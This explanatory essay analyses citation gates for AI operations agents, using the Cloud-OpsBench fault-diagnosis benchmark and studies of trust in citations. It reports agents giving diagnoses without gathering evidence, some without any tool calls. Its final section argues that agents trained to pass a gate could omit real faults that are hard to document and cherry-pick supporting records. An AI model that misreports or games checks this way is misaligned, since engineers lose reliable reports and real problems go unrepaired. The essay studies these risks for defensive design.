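Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Cloud-OpsBench* that agents can overlook such signs. Their benchmark contains 754 faults in two demonstration applications, a shop and a train ticket service. Both run on Kubernetes, software that starts, connects and restarts the parts of an application. The researchers caused each fault in a running system, confirmed that it had the intended effect, and saved the system's state. An agent then investigates with the usual tools, which return saved results, so every agent can find the same evidence.

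Wang and colleagues read a selection of failed runs and found agents that did not treat a missing program, or the lack of logs from a failed component, as evidence. They chose the runs to illustrate different kinds of error, so the study does not show how often this happens.

A citation requirement could make the problem worse, because an agent that has to cite a log line has none to cite. Counting the lines gives it something to put in the evidence record:

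```
Claim       The payment service stopped writing logs at 14:03 UTC.
Source      production logs
Identifier  log volume, service = payment
Window      6 October 2026, 14:01 to 14:05 UTC
Query       log lines per minute where service = payment
Output      14:01 212   14:02 198   14:03 9     14:04 0     14:05 0
Comparison  the same query where service = search
Output      14:01 305   14:02 311   14:03 298   14:04 307   14:05 302
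```

The comparison is needed because a failure of the whole log system would also produce zeros. Even with it, the record doesn't show whether the server is dead or is healthy but no longer forwarding its logs, so the agent should claim only that the logs stopped. The agent also needs payment's normal rate, about 200 lines a minute, because five minutes without logs wouldn't suggest a problem in a service that often goes an hour without writing a message.

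Cloud-OpsBench cannot show how many real problems leave no usable record, because Wang and colleagues kept only faults whose required evidence was in the saved state. They also excluded faults that an engineer could recognise only by comparing the current state with a long history. The benchmark therefore tests only half of the assumption, that agents find evidence when it exists.

### Correct diagnoses that lack evidence

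For each fault, the benchmark lists the facts that an investigation has to establish. Different tool calls can establish the same fact, and the agent may make extra ones. Three of the benchmark's measures concern this evidence:

- Milestone coverage is the share of the required facts that the agent established.
- Evidence-order consistency measures whether it established them in an acceptable order.
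- ECR is the share of investigations in which the agent collected all the required evidence.

These measure what the agent collected, not what it cited, but an agent can't honestly cite an observation it never made.

In one case, customers' requests could not reach the shop's shipping service. Kubernetes sends requests to programs whose label matches a given selector, and here the selector was "shipping_service" while the label was "shippingservice". The agent saw the selector, saw that no program was receiving requests, and correctly reported a mismatch. But it never looked at the label, so it had established only three of the four required facts and the case counted as incomplete.

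In another case, the agent blamed slow responses on a delay in the code. It had seen response times rise from about 2 to 4,004 milliseconds, but it never opened the code, which contained a deliberate three-second pause. The selector diagnosis was a reasonable inference with one step missing, but this one is closer to a confabulated report about a real fault, like the claim that the payment server's disk was full.

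Such cases were common. On the demonstration shop, GPT-5 collected complete evidence in 39% of cases. In 33.1% of all cases its diagnosis was correct but its evidence incomplete, and in 3.9% the evidence was complete but the diagnosis wrong. From these figures one can work out what a strict gate, which accepts a diagnosis only with complete evidence, would have done with 100 of GPT-5's diagnoses:

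| | Complete evidence: accepted | Incomplete evidence: rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 35 | 33 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 4 | 28 |

The gate would have raised the share of correct diagnoses from 68% to 90%, but it would have rejected almost half of the correct ones. On the train ticket service, GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 29.4% of cases. Wang and colleagues audited 100 such runs to check whether the benchmark's list of required evidence was too narrow, and concluded that the agents had mostly stopped too early.

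A gate that sends an incomplete report back to the agent instead of rejecting it would lose fewer true reports. In the shipping case, one more query would have retrieved the label. However, a gate in deployment has no list of the facts required for each incident, because the cause isn't known in advance. It could use a checklist for the type of fault the agent claims. For example, a report of a mismatch would have to show both values.

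Better organised investigations can also close much of the gap. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, in several agent programs with the same limit on diagnostic tool calls. The table compares three of them:

| Agent program | Shop: correct | Shop: complete evidence | Tickets: correct | Tickets: complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 81% | 68% | 55% | 38% |
| Reflection | 84% | 68% | 57% | 36% |
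| Codex | 86% | 83% | 67% | 81% |

ReAct runs the model in a loop of reasoning and tool calls. With Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents, the model collected complete evidence far more often than with ReAct and also gave more correct diagnoses, so the two aims need not conflict. Codex used about 2.3 times as many tokens as ReAct on the shop and 1.6 times as many on the ticket service. Reflection adds a step to ReAct in which the model reviews its diagnosis against the evidence and may investigate further. It also used more tokens than ReAct but did not collect complete evidence more often, which is a reason not to rely on the agent's own review in place of a gate.

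In an earlier version of the benchmark, with 452 faults, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a diagnosis without making any valid tool calls in 32% of runs. A citation requirement would easily have blocked all of these diagnoses, including any that were correct.

### When real problems are rare

Every case in Cloud-OpsBench contains a fault. The invented numbers below illustrate what a gate can achieve on a system that is usually healthy.

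Suppose the shop's agent makes 10,000 checks, which takes about a week at one check a minute. Twenty of them coincide with a real problem. The agent reports 90% of these (18) and also reports a problem in 3% of the 9,980 clean checks (299). Its precision is

18 / (18 + 299) = 5.7%

The engineers would receive about 45 reports a day, of which two or three would be real.

A gate that passes 90% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones would let through about 16.2 true and 29.9 false reports, raising precision to 35%. It would remove 269 false alarms but also block 1.8 reports of real problems.

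This result depends heavily on how many false reports have convincing evidence. If 30% of them carry citations good enough to pass, about 90 get through and precision is only 15%. Such citations can point to real observations. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection on the wrong port, saw it fail, and could then cite that failure as evidence of a fault that did not exist.

Before the gate, the odds that a report is true are 18 to 299, or about 0.06. The gate multiplies these odds by the share of true reports it passes divided by the share of false reports it passes. This factor is 9 for the better gate and 3 for the worse one, but it would have to be nearly 17 for half of the filed reports to be true. To reach that, a gate that passes 90% of true reports could pass only about 5% of false ones.

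The calculation also treats the 1.8 lost problems as a random sample, which they probably would not be. A gate is most likely to reject true reports about the parts of a system that produce the least telemetry, which are also the parts that engineers can see least of. For example, if the shop has just added a gift card service and hasn't set up its traces yet, the agent will struggle to document any fault in it.

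### How strict the gate should be

The right strictness depends on the cost of a missed problem, M, compared with the cost of a false alarm, F. If a share *p* of some group of reports is real, checking them is worthwhile when

*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × F, or *p* > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm takes up half an hour of an engineer's time, and a missed problem leads to 40 hours of repairs and lost business. Reports are worth checking if more than 1.2% of them are real. About 0.7% of the reports that the better gate rejects are real, so it makes sense to reject them. If a missed problem leads to 200 hours of repairs and lost business, the threshold falls to 0.25%, and engineers should check those reports.

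For the same 10,000 checks, the next table gives the total cost of false alarms and of real problems whose reports the gate blocks. It also includes a stricter gate that passes 60% of true reports and 2% of false ones.

| Gate | Real problems passed | Precision | Cost if M = 40 hours | Cost if M = 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 5.7% | 150 hours | 150 hours |
| Passes 90% of true, 10% of false | 16.2 | 35% | 87 hours | 375 hours |
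| Passes 90% of true, 30% of false | 16.2 | 15% | 117 hours | 405 hours |
| Passes 60% of true, 2% of false | 10.8 | 64% | 291 hours | 1,443 hours |

The strictest gate has by far the best precision, so a company that compared gates by precision alone would choose it, even though it has the highest cost in both columns. The better of the other two gates is worth having if a missed problem costs less than about 150 times as much as a false alarm.

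The first row is too optimistic because it assumes that engineers check the 317th report as carefully as the first. If nearly all reports are false, people will skim them and miss real problems even without a gate. A company should also use different thresholds for different faults. A misspelt product name can wait for full evidence, but a possible leak of customers' card numbers should reach someone even if the agent has little evidence.

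Sending rejected reports to a separate queue makes a strict requirement less harmful, because real problems among them are delayed rather than lost. But of the 271 reports rejected each week, only about one in 150 is real. Skimming them at a minute each would take four and a half hours a week to find one or two problems, and few people would keep this up. A program could rerun the queries later, group repeated suspicions about the same component, and move a report up the queue when new evidence arrives. An engineer could then review a short list each day.

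### Trust in citations that nobody opens

A gate with 35% precision still sends engineers about two false reports for every true one, and every report now comes with a source, an identifier and a query. Experiments with the general public suggest that citations make a report more persuasive whether or not they are sound.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citation, one or five. The cited web pages were either ones a search engine had found for the answer or ones taken at random from other participants' questions. Answers with citations earned more trust, and one citation raised trust as much as five. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones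 did.

Participants checked the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). "Checking" meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, so even these participants may not have read the page. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Random citations apparently didn't raise trust among those who checked them. Trust was also generally lower when participants checked citations, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered trust or distrustful people checked more.

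Random web addresses are fairly easy to recognise as wrong. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested more realistic errors in an experiment with 4,927 people, a representative sample of US adults. They showed participants answers from Google's AI search, some with references and some without, and some of the references were invented or broken. Invalid references raised trust just as much as valid ones. An invented trace ID is more like these references than like a random web address, because it looks real until someone looks it up.

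When Li and Aral analysed their nine questions separately, references clearly raised trust for only three. The effect was also smaller among people who had more education or had worked in technology. References might therefore raise engineers' trust less, although the people with technology experience trusted the AI answers more in general.

People rarely open references in ordinary use. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of any chatbot, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. User satisfaction remained high even for chatbots with less accurate references.

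None of these participants was responsible for a running system, and an engineer who has to repair a fault has more reason to check a citation than someone asking about vaccine schedules. Still, requiring citations and leaving readers to check them would be unwise. The report should display records that the gate has not verified differently from those it has. In Li and Aral's results, highlighting passages in which the AI had low confidence reduced trust, which suggests that readers respond to such signals. A visible label such as "suspected, not verified" may therefore work better than a citation that the reader is supposed to check.

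### Time spent checking

Citations could save time even without a gate. If opening the cited trace cut the time to dismiss a false alarm from 30 minutes to 10, dismissing the 299 false alarms in the example would take about 50 hours instead of 150. But citations could also add work, because a false report that cites genuine records takes longer to dismiss than one that cites none.

There is little direct evidence on engineers. Neither Splunk's survey nor Stenberg's account of the hours spent on curl reports compares reports with and without evidence records. Li and Aral compared answers with and without references, but with members of the public. People clicked more and spent longer on an answer when it had references. The extra time does not seem to have helped them spot invalid references, since they trusted answers equally whether the references were valid or invalid. The people who trusted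 the AI most spent the least time evaluating its answers.

A company could run a more useful test on its own staff by giving engineers a mix of true and false reports from past incidents, with the evidence records removed from a random half of the reports. It would measure how long engineers took to judge each report and whether they were right. If the records made engineers faster but also led them to accept more false reports, the time saved would not be worth much.

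### Agents that learn to pass the gate

So far the agent has stayed the same while the gate changed. But developers may train an agent on its accepted reports, or compare several agents and keep the one whose reports pass most often. Both practices favour agents that report what is easy to cite.

Suppose the shop's agent earns a point for each accepted report, loses a point for each rejected one, and gets nothing for silence. It suspects two problems. A disk is 97% full, which a single metric shows, so the report has a 95% chance of passing. Some orders also seem to have the wrong delivery address, but no log records this, and the report has a 30% chance. The expected scores are

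Disk: 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9
Addresses: 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4

Unlike the exams that reward guessing, this scoring rewards the agent for claiming too little. The agent scores highest by reporting the disk and leaving out the addresses, even if its suspicion about the addresses is correct and they matter far more. The company would see a higher acceptance rate and better precision, but neither figure would show that a report was missing.

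An agent could also learn to make weak reports look well supported by citing only the records that fit its claim. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024), which trains models to cite more accurately, warns in its ethics statement that a model may cherry-pick, as people do, when its passages contain misinformation or lack relevant context. It also warns that a correctly cited passage can still be false or misleading. These warnings are not experimental results.

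The claim that monitoring agents will adapt to a gate in these ways also rests on argument rather than observation. Wang and colleagues come closest to testing it, but they gave agents examples to read rather than training them. In the earlier version of Cloud-OpsBench, the examples were three records of past diagnoses. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 49% to 70%, but the share of its runs with no valid tool call also rose, from 2% to 13%. For Qwen3-235B, accuracy rose from 50% to 59% and that share rose from 17% to 30%. The examples came from the same category of fault, so the agents may have guessed the cause from them without looking at the system.

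In the current version, the examples were successful GPT-5 investigations, matched to the new incident by its symptoms. On the demonstration shop, they improved accuracy and raised the share of cases with complete evidence from 62% to 75% on average across three models. On the ticket service, average accuracy fell from 58% to 56%, while the share of cases with complete evidence rose from 40% to 46%. Together, these results show that past successes can increase or decrease the evidence an agent gathers, and that accuracy does not always change in the same direction. They do not show whether an agent would stop reporting faults that are hard to document.

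To find out, developers would need to measure what the agent leaves out. In a test copy of the shop, they could plant faults that leave few records and compare how often the agent reports them before and after training with the gate. In production, they could search the agent's tool calls from each outage it did not report for signs that it had seen something. Rewarding the agent for suspicions that later prove correct would also make it less likely to stay silent, as long as training also penalizes suspicions that prove wrong.
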